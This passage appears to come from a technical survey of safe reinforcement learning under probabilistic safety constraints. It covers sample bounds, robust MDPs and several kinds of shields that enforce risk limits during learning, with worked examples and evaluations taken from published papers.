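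This bound is a poor guide to how much data to collect, because it allows for an environment in which every action can lead to any of the 100 states and every error increases the risk. If each action has at most four possible next states and the designer knows which ones, the figure falls to 93 million, which is still impractical for a robot. The bound is more useful for showing what makes the problem hard. Doubling the horizon or halving the permitted error quadruples the number of visits needed, while reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.005% adds only 9%. The bound also proves that the number of visits needed grows at most polynomially with the number of states.

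### Robust MDPs

Instead of fixing a precision in advance, one can work out how much uncertainty the data leave and check whether the requirement holds despite it. A robust MDP does this by replacing each next-state distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible ones. An imagined adversary picks a distribution from the set each time the agent acts. The minimum violation probability in the worst case satisfies

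$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

for states that are not unsafe. This is the equation from the previous section with a maximum added, and value iteration still works.

The maximum is easy to compute when the sets come from intervals. Suppose an action leads to a safe state with probability 0.85 to 0.95, to a risky state with probability 0.04 to 0.10, and to a crash with probability 0 to 0.02. The risky state has a violation probability of 0.2. The adversary assigns as much probability as it can to the crash, then to the risky state, and leaves the remaining 0.88 for the safe state. The worst-case risk is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.04.

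For the overheating machine, always choosing "fast" has a true violation probability of 26.4%, so it breaks a 25% limit. Suppose a designer has seen 1,000 uses of "fast", and 85 of them overheated the machine. The true overheating rate is 10%, and a sample with 85 or fewer overheatings comes up about 6% of the time. A check that uses the point estimate of 8.5% gives a violation probability of 21% and accepts the policy. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 6.8% to 10.4%, and its upper end gives a violation probability of 28%, so the robust check rejects the policy.

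Robust checks can be too pessimistic because the adversary may be more hostile than any real environment. It can choose new probabilities at every step and make them bad for every action at once. Making the sets depend on one another would reduce this pessimism, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best policy then becomes NP-hard in general.

### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses robust MDPs to protect a learning agent. The method has three steps:

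1. Sample every state-action pair in a simulator and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability, dividing the confidence error among the intervals.
2. Combine the resulting robust MDP with the automaton and use robust value iteration to compute an upper bound $\beta$ on the worst-case minimum violation probability of every state.
3. Train the agent with a shield, which permits only those random choices of action that keep the worst-case risk within what is left of the risk limit.

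Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound if $\beta$ at the start is no higher than the risk limit. With the chosen confidence, every policy the shield permits then respects the limit in the real environment, both during and after training, and the agent always has a permitted choice.

A shield that permitted only one very timid policy would be sound too, so the optimality theorem is just as important. It applies if $\beta$ at the start is strictly below the limit and the shield's simplified view of the state satisfies a technical condition, which always holds if the shield sees the full state. Let $e$ be the largest error in $\beta$, $m$ the gap between the risk limit and $\beta$ at the start, and $B$ a bound on the size of the total return. Compared with the best policy that is safe for all probabilities in the sets, the shield then reduces the return by at most

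$$2B\,\frac{e}{e+m}$$

With $e = 0.0001$ and $m = 0.02$, the loss is at most 1% of $B$. If $\beta$ is exact, there is no loss.

A further theorem compares the result with the best safe policy in the *true* environment. The additional loss goes to zero as the sets shrink, but the undiscounted bound on it is very loose because it includes a limit on how long a run can remain undecided. With ten product states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the general value that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give for this limit is a hundred billion steps.

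They tested the method on two versions each of three environments:

| Environment | Requirement | Risk limit | States the shield needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Colour bomb grid | never touch a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Colour bomb grid, LTL version | after touching a bomb, start two consecutive steps with a medic within 10 steps | 1% | 4,950 |
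| Pacman | avoid the ghost | 5% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | avoid the ghost, though 10% of moves go wrong | 50% | 4,624 |

The Pacman shields need so few states because they ignore the coins. There are up to $2^{28}$ combinations of remaining coins, but the coins only affect the reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in each environment. One used the true probabilities and another point estimates. The other two were robust, with an overall confidence of 95%, and differed in whether the designer knew which transitions were possible. The number of samples per state-action pair ranged from 10 to 20,000.

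The robust shields met the required safety level in all the environments. The shield that used point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required level with small and medium samples. With few samples, the robust shields were overly cautious and earned less. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the robust shields earned nearly as much reward as the shield that used the true probabilities.

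These results appear as plots, and each evaluation used 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. That is enough to detect a shield that often fails, but too few to confirm that a shield meets a strict limit. Even if a single policy had no violations in 45 episodes, this would show only that its violation probability is at most 6.4%, with 95% confidence. The claim that the robust shields meet the 1% and 5% limits therefore depends on the proofs.

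At most 20,000 samples per pair is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the *RECREG* calculation. Four of the six limits were a generous 50%, and the robust calculation also depends on the data. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrow for probabilities near 0 or 1, and uncertainty about a transition increases the computed risk only if the transition affects safety.

The agent is safe during training, but the sampling before training has no shield and includes dangerous actions, so it needs a simulator or existing data. Small samples may also not yield a shield, and a designer will be tempted to keep sampling until one appears. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid when sampling stops this way, for the reason Kueffner and colleagues give. They found the same mistake in most earlier algorithms that alternate between sampling an MDP and solving it, which invalidates those algorithms'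 correctness proofs. Their replacement uses confidence sequences and can also bound the expected value of $\beta$ after an action without first bounding each transition probability. It needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

### Requirements without a time limit

Most of the guarantees so far are for runs of limited length. If a run can go on forever, no fixed number of samples is always enough. Suppose a machine must never fail and has two motors, A and B, and the agent chooses which one to use at each step. There are two possible environments. In the first, motor A never fails and motor B fails with probability one in a hundred million per step. In the second, the motors are swapped. If the agent always uses the motor that can fail, the machine is certain to fail eventually.

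An agent that tries each motor a million times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure in either environment. The data are then the same in both, so in at least one of them the agent picks the wrong motor about half the time or more. A hundred times as many trials would not solve the problem, since the failure probability could be a hundred times smaller too. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a similar example from Alur and colleagues. The example shows that no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee for all such requirements if the number of samples it uses may depend only on the numbers of states and actions, the tolerance and the confidence error.

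A time limit removes this difficulty, because a tiny change in a transition probability has little effect on a short run, even though it can completely change the outcome of an endless one. Over 1,000 steps, even the bad motor fails with a probability of only 0.00001, so either choice is fine.

For endless runs, the designer has to add an assumption:

- **Known transitions.** If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the graph search from the previous section finds the good motor without a single trial. Other violation probabilities still have to be estimated.
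- **A smallest probability.** Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the motor cannot fail. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this assumption when the possible transitions are unknown. In their colour bomb grid, with $p_{\min} = 0.025$ and 95% confidence for all transitions together, an action that always has the same result would need about 640 samples to rule out any other.
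- **A finite detection horizon.** Goodall and Belardinelli assume there is a number of steps $H^*$ within which every excessive risk shows itself. If an action's violation probability ever reaches the limit for its step, it already does so within $H^*$ steps. This is plausible for a submarine that runs out of oxygen after a known time. For the bad motor and a 1% limit, $H^*$ would have to be about a million, and the required number of visits grows with its square.

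The last two assumptions cannot be checked with the same data, because an agent that has seen no failures cannot tell a motor that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing $H^*$ until the agent reaches the desired safety level, which is a reasonable way to tune the method but does not show that the assumption holds.

Perez and colleagues use a more general quantity, the recurrence time $T$, which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into a set of states that it will never leave and to visit each of them twice. Given $T$, their algorithm has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of finding a policy whose probability of meeting the requirement is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples is polynomial in $T$, the numbers of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. An upper bound on $T$ can be calculated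 from $p_{\min}$, but with 10 states, $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about a trillion steps. The algorithm explores by treating any action it has not tried often enough as certain to succeed. It will therefore try dangerous actions repeatedly, so it is suitable for a simulator but not for a robot that has to be safe while it learns.

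## What the constraint asks of a policy

The machine example is small enough to find the best policy by hand. The machine may overheat at most once in 10 steps, and each fast step has a 10% chance of overheating it. Suppose the risk limit is 5% and the agent maximises total undiscounted reward.

| Policy | Violation probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "fast" with probability 0.368 at every step | 5% | 3.68 |
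| "fast" for three steps, with probability 0.905 on the fourth, then "slow" | 5% | 3.91 |
| "fast" until the first overheating, then "slow" | 0 | 6.51 |
| best policy if a violation ends the run | 5% | 7.01 |
| best policy if the run continues after a violation | 5% | 7.35 |

Before the first overheating, a fast step cannot cause a violation, so the best policies always go fast. This earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51. After the first overheating, each fast step earns 1 and has a 10% chance of causing a violation, so a limit of 5% allows half a fast step per run on average. If a violation ends the run, the best possible reward is therefore 6.51 + 0.5 = 7.01, regardless of when the agent takes the risk.

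If the run continues, timing matters. After a violation the agent has nothing left to protect, so it goes fast for all the remaining steps. Let $v_k$ be the probability that the violation happens on the step taken with $k$ steps left. The expected reward is then

$$6.51 + \sum_k v_k\,(10 + k - 1), \qquad \sum_k v_k \le 0.05$$

The 10 is the reward from the fast steps needed per violation, and $k-1$ is the number of steps left afterwards, when going fast no longer adds to the violation probability. Taking a risk therefore yields the most reward early in the run. After the first overheating, the best policy goes fast with 9 or 8 steps left, goes fast with probability 0.905 with 7 left, and then stays slow unless a violation has happened. The violation probabilities for these three steps are 0.010, 0.018 and 0.022, which add up to 5%. The policy's reward is 7.35.

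### Memory

The first two policies in the table do not remember whether the machine has overheated. The automaton state records this, but without it they have to be careful in every run, although most of the danger is in runs that have already had one overheating. As a result, they earn little more than half of the best reward.

Memoryless policies on the product are enough for minimising the violation probability, but they can fail to maximise reward under a limit above zero, so Goodall and Belardinelli's claim that they preserve optimality does not always hold. Suppose the machine runs forever, with a discounted reward, and has overheated once. In this state, a memoryless policy on the product must either always go slow or go fast with some fixed probability at every step, which makes a violation certain eventually. A better policy goes fast with probability 0.5 on the first step after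 the overheating and stays slow from then on. Its violation probability is 5%, and it earns more than the policy that always goes slow. But it has to remember that it has already made this random choice, and neither the machine's state nor the automaton's state records that.

This is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow history-dependent policies in *Probabilistic Shielding*. The 10-step machine avoids the problem because its state includes the step number.

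### Random choices

With 7 steps left, the machine has overheated exactly once in 24.3% of runs. Going fast in all of these runs would add 2.43 percentage points to the violation probability, but only 2.2 points of the limit remain. The policy therefore goes fast with probability 2.2/2.43, or about 0.905.

More memory cannot replace the random choice here, because no deterministic policy is optimal. The 24.3% consists of three equally likely histories, in which the first overheating happened on step 1, 2 or 3. A deterministic policy can go fast after some of these histories, but going fast after two leaves part of the limit unused, and going fast after all three exceeds it.

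Avoiding randomness can sacrifice little reward. A policy that, after the first overheating, goes fast only when 9 or 5 steps are left has a violation probability of 4.995% and earns 7.25. For a system that people have to test or certify, repeatable behaviour may be worth giving up 0.1 of reward.

Randomisation is necessary only because the limit is above zero. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem for the case where the agent must avoid a set of states with probability 1. If any policy can do this, then a deterministic policy that uses only the current state earns the highest discounted reward of all the policies that can. With a limit of zero, the best policy for the machine is to slow down after the first overheating.

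### The limit as a target

The best policies use the full 5% violation allowance, even though a policy with no violations earns a reward of 6.51. An agent that maximises reward will take any permitted risk that increases its reward. A designer should therefore set the limit at a violation rate they would accept in practice. If they set a looser limit and hope the agent will normally stay well below it, the agent is likely to reach that limit.

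For the machine, lowering the risk limit from 5% to 4% reduces the reward by 0.16, or about 2%. Many designers would accept that trade-off, but the agent has no incentive to make it, because the constraint doesn't reward it for reducing risk below the limit.

The constraint also has no effect after a violation, so the best policy then goes fast until the end of the run. About half of the runs with a second overheating have a third. Worse, a violation increases the reward the agent can earn. With 9 steps left, a second overheating lets the agent earn 8 more, which is why the best policy takes its risks early.

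### Where the agent takes its risk

Goodall and colleagues show in their tutorial how the agent divides its risk between branches of a run. The first step leads to a rare branch with probability 0.1 and to a common branch with probability 0.9. On each branch, the agent chooses between a safe action and one that is certain to cause a violation. The risk limit is 50%.

| Branch | Reward for the safe action | Reward for the violating action |
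|---|---|---|
| rare (0.1) | 0 | 2 |
| common (0.9) | 1 | 1 in the first version, 1,000 in the second |

In the first version, the best policy takes the violating action on the rare branch and the safe action on the common one. The overall violation probability is 10%, although the limit is 50%, because a violation on the common branch would earn no extra reward.

In the second version, violating on the common branch earns 999 more reward than the safe action. The best policy now takes the violating action there with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, which uses up the entire limit. On the rare branch it switches to the safe action and gives up the reward of 2. The agent changes its behavior on the rare branch, where nothing has changed, only because violating on the common branch now earns more.

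In the first version, the policy respects the limit even though, in the rare branch, the agent chooses a certain violation when a safe alternative is available.

### A fault of the agent or of the specification

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They study limits on expected cost for agents that cannot fully observe their environment. In their example, a rover must choose between two tunnels in a cave, with a limit of 5 on the expected cost. Tunnel A has a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel B is certain to be free of rocks. If the rover's sensor, which is right 80% of the time, indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering A rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters tunnel A, because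 the low cost in the runs where the sensor indicates no rocks brings the average down to 5.

Ho and colleagues blame the problem formulation, not the algorithms that solve it. That seems right, because the agent has found the best policy that meets its constraint, and a better learning algorithm would only find the same policy more reliably. Requiring a deterministic policy would not help either, since the rover's policy and the first branching policy are both deterministic.

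Whether the specification is wrong depends on what the designer cares about. If only the number of violations across a large fleet matters, a guaranteed violation in 10% of runs is as bad as a 10% chance of one in every run, and the agent is right to take the risk where it gains the most reward. But the branches may affect different people. A delivery drone that meets a 1% limit by flying recklessly over one district puts all of the risk on that district's residents. A designer who would stop the agent once it entered the rare branch also wants something that the limit alone does not express.

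### Ending the run at a violation

The simplest remedy is to end the run at the first violation, so that the agent earns nothing afterwards. For the machine, this lowers the best reward from 7.35 to 7.01. The 0.34 difference is exactly what the agent used to earn after violations, so ending the run loses nothing of value to a designer who never wanted that reward counted.

The remedy has other drawbacks. It works only if stopping is possible and safe, and a drone that has just entered forbidden airspace still has to land. If training episodes always end at a violation, the agent also never learns what to do after one. Negative rewards can also give the agent an incentive to end the run early. In MiniPacman, each step without food has a reward of −1, so being caught would spare the agent later penalties. The designer would have to add a final penalty or shift the rewards so that ending early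 never increases the total reward.

Ending the run also does nothing about the branching example, where each run is over after the violation anyway.

### Adding requirements for what happens afterwards

A designer can instead specify what the agent must still do after a violation. For the machine, a second requirement could forbid a third overheating. Its automaton needs one more state than the original to count the third overheating. If the limit on this requirement is zero, the agent can never go fast after the second overheating, and the best reward is again 7.01. A limit slightly above zero would let it go fast occasionally after that point.

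Splitting up a combined requirement helps in the same way. The first Seaquest requirement joins the surfacing rule, the oxygen rule and the collision rule with "and". Once the submarine surfaces without a diver, it has violated the whole formula, and later collisions make no difference to the constraint. With three separate requirements, each with its own limit, the other two still apply. If the limits are 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.4%, the chance of breaking any rule is still at most 1%, but the agent can no longer use an unused part of the oxygen limit to take collision risks that would earn more reward.

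Several limits are also harder to enforce than one. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) notes in its survey of known results that, if the transition probabilities are known, a linear programme can find a policy that meets them all in polynomial time. In reinforcement learning, however, earlier shields for several simultaneous limits did not strictly guarantee that the agent would meet them, according to *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli).

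### Limits that hold again from later states

The branching example needs a different kind of requirement, one that limits the risk again once the agent knows which branch it is on. One version is that the violation probability must be at most 5% from every state the run reaches before a violation. Linear temporal logic cannot express this, because its formulas describe single traces. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can, because it allows statements about probability inside other formulas. $P_{\ge q}(\varphi)$ is true in a state if a run from there satisfies $\varphi$ with probability at least $q$. The requirement becomes

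$$P_{\ge 1}\big(G(\text{violated} \vee P_{\ge 0.95}(G\,\neg\text{violated}))\big)$$

The best policy for the machine under the plain limit falls far short of this requirement. The remaining risk is 26% if the machine first overheats on step 1, 18% if it does so on step 2, and 9% on step 3. 27% of runs reach a state with a remaining risk above 5%.

Under the nested requirement, the best policy goes fast with probability 0.5 on the step after the first overheating and then stays slow. It earns a reward of 6.96 and has a violation probability of 3.1%. It cannot reach the allowed 5% because the runs without an early overheating no longer offset extra risk in the others. In the branching example, a 50% limit on each branch lowers the best reward from 1.1 to 1.0 in the first version and from 500.4 to about 450.6 in the second.

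This requirement applies to a single policy that the agent follows throughout. Recomputing the plan at every step with a fresh 5% limit is unsafe. After the first overheating, each new plan would start by going fast with probability 0.5 and go slow afterwards, but the agent would replace the plan before reaching the slow steps. The violation probability over 10 steps would be about 15%, three times the limit.

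Ho and colleagues propose a stricter rule for expected costs. At every point in a run, the expected cost of the actions already taken plus the expected future cost must stay within the original limit. They prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal under this rule. They present the rule as a compromise between a limit on the average and a ban on every violation, but for the machine it has the same effect as a ban. A fast step after the first overheating has an expected cost of 0.1, which already exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the best reward is 6.51.

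The requirement above belongs to safe-PCTL, the part of PCTL for which a finite amount of behaviour can reveal a violation but never prove that the requirement holds. Safe-PCTL is expressive, but Ohlmann and colleagues report that nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide, for every safe-PCTL formula and every MDP, if a suitable policy exists when policies may use memory and randomness. Individual formulas can still be easy to decide, as in the machine example.

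Ohlmann and colleagues therefore define a smaller language, Continuing PCTL (CPCTL). It has no "or" between state formulas and no "next" operator, and it restricts a variant of "until". It still allows nesting, and they prove that some of its formulas have no equivalent without nesting. They also give a value iteration algorithm that finds a policy whenever the formula can be satisfied with slightly higher probabilities than it requires.

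The main example of a CPCTL requirement in *SC2* is

$$P_{\ge q}\big(G\,P_{\ge 0.6}(G\,\neg\text{unsafe})\big)$$

with $q$ = 0.5 or 0.9. The inner part is true in states from which the agent will stay safe forever with probability at least 60%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that a human might take over in any other state. The whole formula then means that, with probability at least $q$, no takeover is ever needed.

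Because the formula leaves out "or", an unsafe state fails the inner part, and $q = 1$ would forbid every violation. The designer has to choose $q$ below 1 to permit any risk, and the formula then does not constrain a run after its first bad state. With $q = 0.9$, the agent may still give up on safety in a branch with probability 10%. The nested formula gives an earlier warning than the plain limit, but it still lets the agent sacrifice rare branches.

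A nested requirement can also conflict with ordinary safety. Ohlmann and colleagues construct an MDP in which the safest policy avoids the unsafe states with probability 3/4. Their nested formula requires the agent to stay, with probability at least 7/12, in states from which the chance of remaining safe is at least 7/12. The safest policy does this with probability only 1/2, while another policy does it with probability 2/3. In one of their experiments, a robot crosses a slippery floor with unsafe edges, and a wall divides its route into two corridors. The best policy for the nested formula takes the corridor with the higher overall risk of reaching an unsafe edge, because it is less likely to lead through high-risk states. A designer who adds a nested requirement should therefore keep the plain limit as well.

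The computation is also heavier. A plain limit requires one number per state, the minimum violation probability, while a CPCTL formula requires a set of achievable combinations of probabilities, with one probability for each nested part. Improving one probability may worsen another. The agent has to carry the current combination as part of its state and choose a new one for every possible next state. *SC2* does this during learning, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training and that the best policy within the shield is optimal among all safe policies. Their implementation needs discrete environments and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. They ran it on four tasks, including a Pacman maze with more than 100,000 states with the coins left out. They had no competing method to compare it with, so the experiments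 show the approach is feasible at this size but not how much reward a better algorithm might gain.

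## Enforcing the limit while the agent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error proposes many bad actions before it finds good ones, so something else has to keep the violation probability within the limit during training. A shield can do this by replacing a proposed action, as in the design of Alshiekh and colleagues, or by giving the agent a restricted set of actions to choose from. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each kind of shield into the other, so the difference matters little here. Most of the shields in this section work on the product MDP and need its transition probabilities, or at least the ones that affect safety.

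### A limit of zero

A limit of zero risk is easier to enforce than a nonzero one. The graph search described earlier finds the surely safe states, from which some policy avoids a violation with certainty. In such a state, the shield permits an action only if every possible next state is also surely safe. If the agent proposes any other action, the shield in Goodall and colleagues' algorithm replaces it with a permitted one, picked at random or by a fixed order of preference. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent.

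A shielded run stays in the surely safe states, so it never violates the requirement. The shield is also minimally restrictive, meaning it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. If a policy has some chance of proposing a blocked action, then without the shield it has some chance of reaching a state from which every policy has a positive violation probability, so its own violation probability is positive. Policies with zero risk therefore never propose a blocked action, and the agent can still learn the best of them.

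For the machine that is allowed to overheat once in 10 steps, this shield permits "fast" only until the first overheating. If the designer would accept a 5% risk, the shield lowers the best possible reward from 7.35 to 6.51.

### Why judging each action separately fails

A natural extension to positive limits is to block only those actions that are much riskier than the safest one. Let

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

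be the violation probability if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible, where $\beta$ is the minimum violation probability as before. A delta-shield, which Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2020, permits $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \beta(s)$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the confidence error). With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one.

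Heck and colleagues show with a three-state example that such risks can add up. In each of the first two states, the agent can take a careful action, which always leads to the next state, or a risky one, which causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In the third state, every action causes a violation with probability 0.1. The safest policy therefore has a violation probability of 0.1. One risky action raises it to 0.19, and two raise it to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

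Suppose the limit is 0.2. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield permits the risky action in the first state because its risk, 0.19, is less than twice the minimum of 0.1. The second state has the same two values, and the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken, so it permits the risky action there too. The total risk is then 0.271, which exceeds the limit. In a longer chain with 20 such choices, the risk permitted with $\delta = 0.5$ would be 0.89. If $\delta$ is above 0.53, the shield blocks the risky action in both states, although taking it once would stay within the limit. No value of $\delta$ gives the right result for an agent that always picks a single action.

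Heck and colleagues also prove that a delta-shield can let the agent exceed the limit within a single step. If the minimum violation probability equals the limit, say 0.1, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits an action with a risk of 0.2. In other environments, a delta-shield blocks actions even though no policy could exceed the limit.

When the minimum is zero, multiplying by $\delta$ has no effect, and the shield blocks every action with any risk. An additive version limits the difference between $r(s,a)$ and $\beta(s)$. For the machine, going fast after the first overheating has a risk of 0.1, while going slow has a risk of 0. If the additive shield allows a difference of 0.1 or more, an agent that always goes fast keeps its full violation probability of 26.4%. If it allows less, that agent can never go fast after the first overheating.

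### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that remembers the whole run, can have both of the properties it should have: every policy respects the limit once the shield has modified it, and every policy that already respects the limit stays unchanged. They define a shield as any rule that takes the run so far and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and returns the choice to carry out.

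The proof uses the earlier two-state example, in which the two states are equally likely and each has one safe action and one that is certain to cause a violation. The limit is 50%. The proof assumes that a shield has both properties.

1. A policy that takes the dangerous action in both states has a violation probability of 100%. The shield must therefore change its choice in at least one of them, say the first.
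2. Another policy takes the dangerous action in the first state and the safe one in the second. Its violation probability is exactly 50%, so the shield must leave it alone.
3. When the run reaches the first state, the two policies have produced the same run and propose the same action. The shield has the same input in both cases, so it must either change both choices or neither. This contradicts the first two steps.

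If the shield changes the choice in the second state instead, the same argument applies with the states swapped. The example also extends to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 1%, the run enters the example with probability 2% and otherwise ends safely.

The two policies differ only in what they would do in the state this run did not reach. With a limit of zero, that difference doesn't matter, because a dangerous action in either state would exceed the limit.

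### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield of this kind has to rely on some assumption about the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues treats the agent as if it acted as safely as possible everywhere except along the current run. It permits the choice $x_t$, a distribution over actions, if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(r(s_k, x_k) - \beta(s_k)\big) \le \epsilon - \beta(s_0).$$

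Here $h_k$ is the run up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability under the choices made so far, and $r(s_k, x_k)$ is the average of $r(s_k, a)$ over the actions in $x_k$. Each term is the extra risk of one choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. When the sum would exceed the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions.

This shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but its safety guarantee is weak. For each run, some safe policy would have made the same choices, but the policy that produces all the runs may be unsafe. In the two-state example, the shield permits the dangerous action in both states because each adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the sum of its own run, and the violation probability is then 100%.

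This can give little protection, as the machine example shows. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent always proposes "fast". Any particular sequence of overheatings has a small probability, so the weighted risks are small too. The shield intervenes only in runs where the first overheating happens on step 1 or 2, and even in those runs it permits the next six or seven fast steps. The violation probability drops from 26.4% to 24.5%, which is still almost five times the limit.

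The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent acts as dangerously as possible outside the current run. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices were than the most dangerous ones, again weighted by the probability of reaching each choice. The shield permits a risky choice only if this sum is at least the maximum violation probability from the start minus the limit. The total risk then stays within the limit even if the agent is that dangerous everywhere else.

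Every policy is therefore safe under this shield. Its guarantee on permissiveness is the weak one, under which it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. This condition is usually easy to satisfy. With the 5% limit, the shield never lets an agent that goes fast from the beginning go fast after an overheating. To be allowed to, the agent would have to go slow for the first seven steps, after which going fast for the remaining three has a risk of only 2.8%.

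In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the pessimistic shield blocks the risky action in the first state. It permits that action in the second state, because by then the agent has taken the careful action once.

### Saturated shields

Some shields between these two always respect the limit but would stop doing so if they permitted any further policy. Heck and colleagues call these shields saturated. In the two-state example, one saturated shield permits the dangerous action with probability up to 0.3 in the first state and up to 0.7 in the second. Any other pair of caps that adds up to 1 gives another saturated shield. None of these shields is more permissive than the others overall, because each permits policies that the others block.

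Saturated shields exist for every environment and every limit that some policy can meet, but the existence proof does not show how to compute one. Heck and colleagues build safe shields step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's proposed choices. For each choice, they compute the highest violation probability that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted it. If the result is within the limit, they add the choice permanently. In the two-state example, the log might first contain the dangerous action in the first state, which raises the worst case to 50%. Adding the dangerous action in the second state would raise it to 100%, so they leave that action out. If the log had the opposite order, the shield would permit the dangerous action in the second state and leave out the one in the first.

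The offline version uses a log collected in advance. The online version starts without data and updates the shield after every episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Updating mid-episode would be unsafe. In the two-state example, the run reaches one of the two states at random, the agent proposes the dangerous action there, and the shield would allow it because the worst-case probability of a violation is still only 50%. The same would have happened in the other state, so every run would end in a violation.

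### The evaluation

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. They used three agents and three risk limits in each environment, for a total of 36 combinations. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid one learned from a reward that favours safe choices, and the third acted at random. The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the violation probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

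| Environment (states) | No shield | Zero-risk | Additive delta | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 100% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management (797) | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 16.5%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task (1,859) | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 24.2%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
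| Large drone task (87,000) | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The pessimistic shield permitted almost exactly as much as the zero-risk shield. The original, multiplicative delta-shield did too, because the minimum violation probability was zero in all four environments. The additive delta-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often either permitted nearly everything or blocked every risk, as it does for the machine.

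The optimistic shield's 16.5% violation probability in the power management task is misleadingly low. This shield permitted almost every choice, so its violation probability should be close to the unshielded agent's 47.9%. Heck and colleagues estimated the optimistic and online results from 50-step episodes, which miss later violations, but calculated the other results by model checking. This difference probably explains the gap. The online shield's 6.2% may therefore also be too low, although the proof still guarantees that its violation probability is at most 20%.

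The step-by-step shields sometimes block choices of agents that are already safe. Without a shield, the timid agent in the small drone task had a violation probability of 1.4%, far below the 20% limit, but the offline shield still blocked about 14% of its choices. The impossibility theorem shows that no safe shield can avoid such interference in every environment.

The computation was manageable. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-risk shield, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of memory. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. Heck and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the current state, not the history. It worked well in the power management task, where it permitted 92% of the greedy agent's choices, but in the large drone task it permitted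 no more than the zero-risk shield.

### Putting the risk budget in the state

To choose a saturated shield, a designer must decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk among the possible courses of a run. The best division depends on the rewards, so the designer rarely knows it. In *Probabilistic Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent choose the division and learn to choose it well.

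They add a number $b$ to each state, the risk budget, which starts at the limit $\epsilon$. At each step the agent chooses a distribution $x$ over actions and also declares a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the declaration if

$$\sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

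The agent assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to each possible next state $s'$. The average of these budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than its minimum violation probability $\beta(s')$. The environment then moves to one of these states, and that state's budget becomes the current one. An unsafe state has $\beta = 1$, so the agent must assign it a budget of 100%.

Under a 5% limit, the best policy runs the machine fast until it first overheats, so each of these steps has a 0.1 probability of overheating it.

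| Step | Current budget | Next budget after a first overheating | Next budget otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
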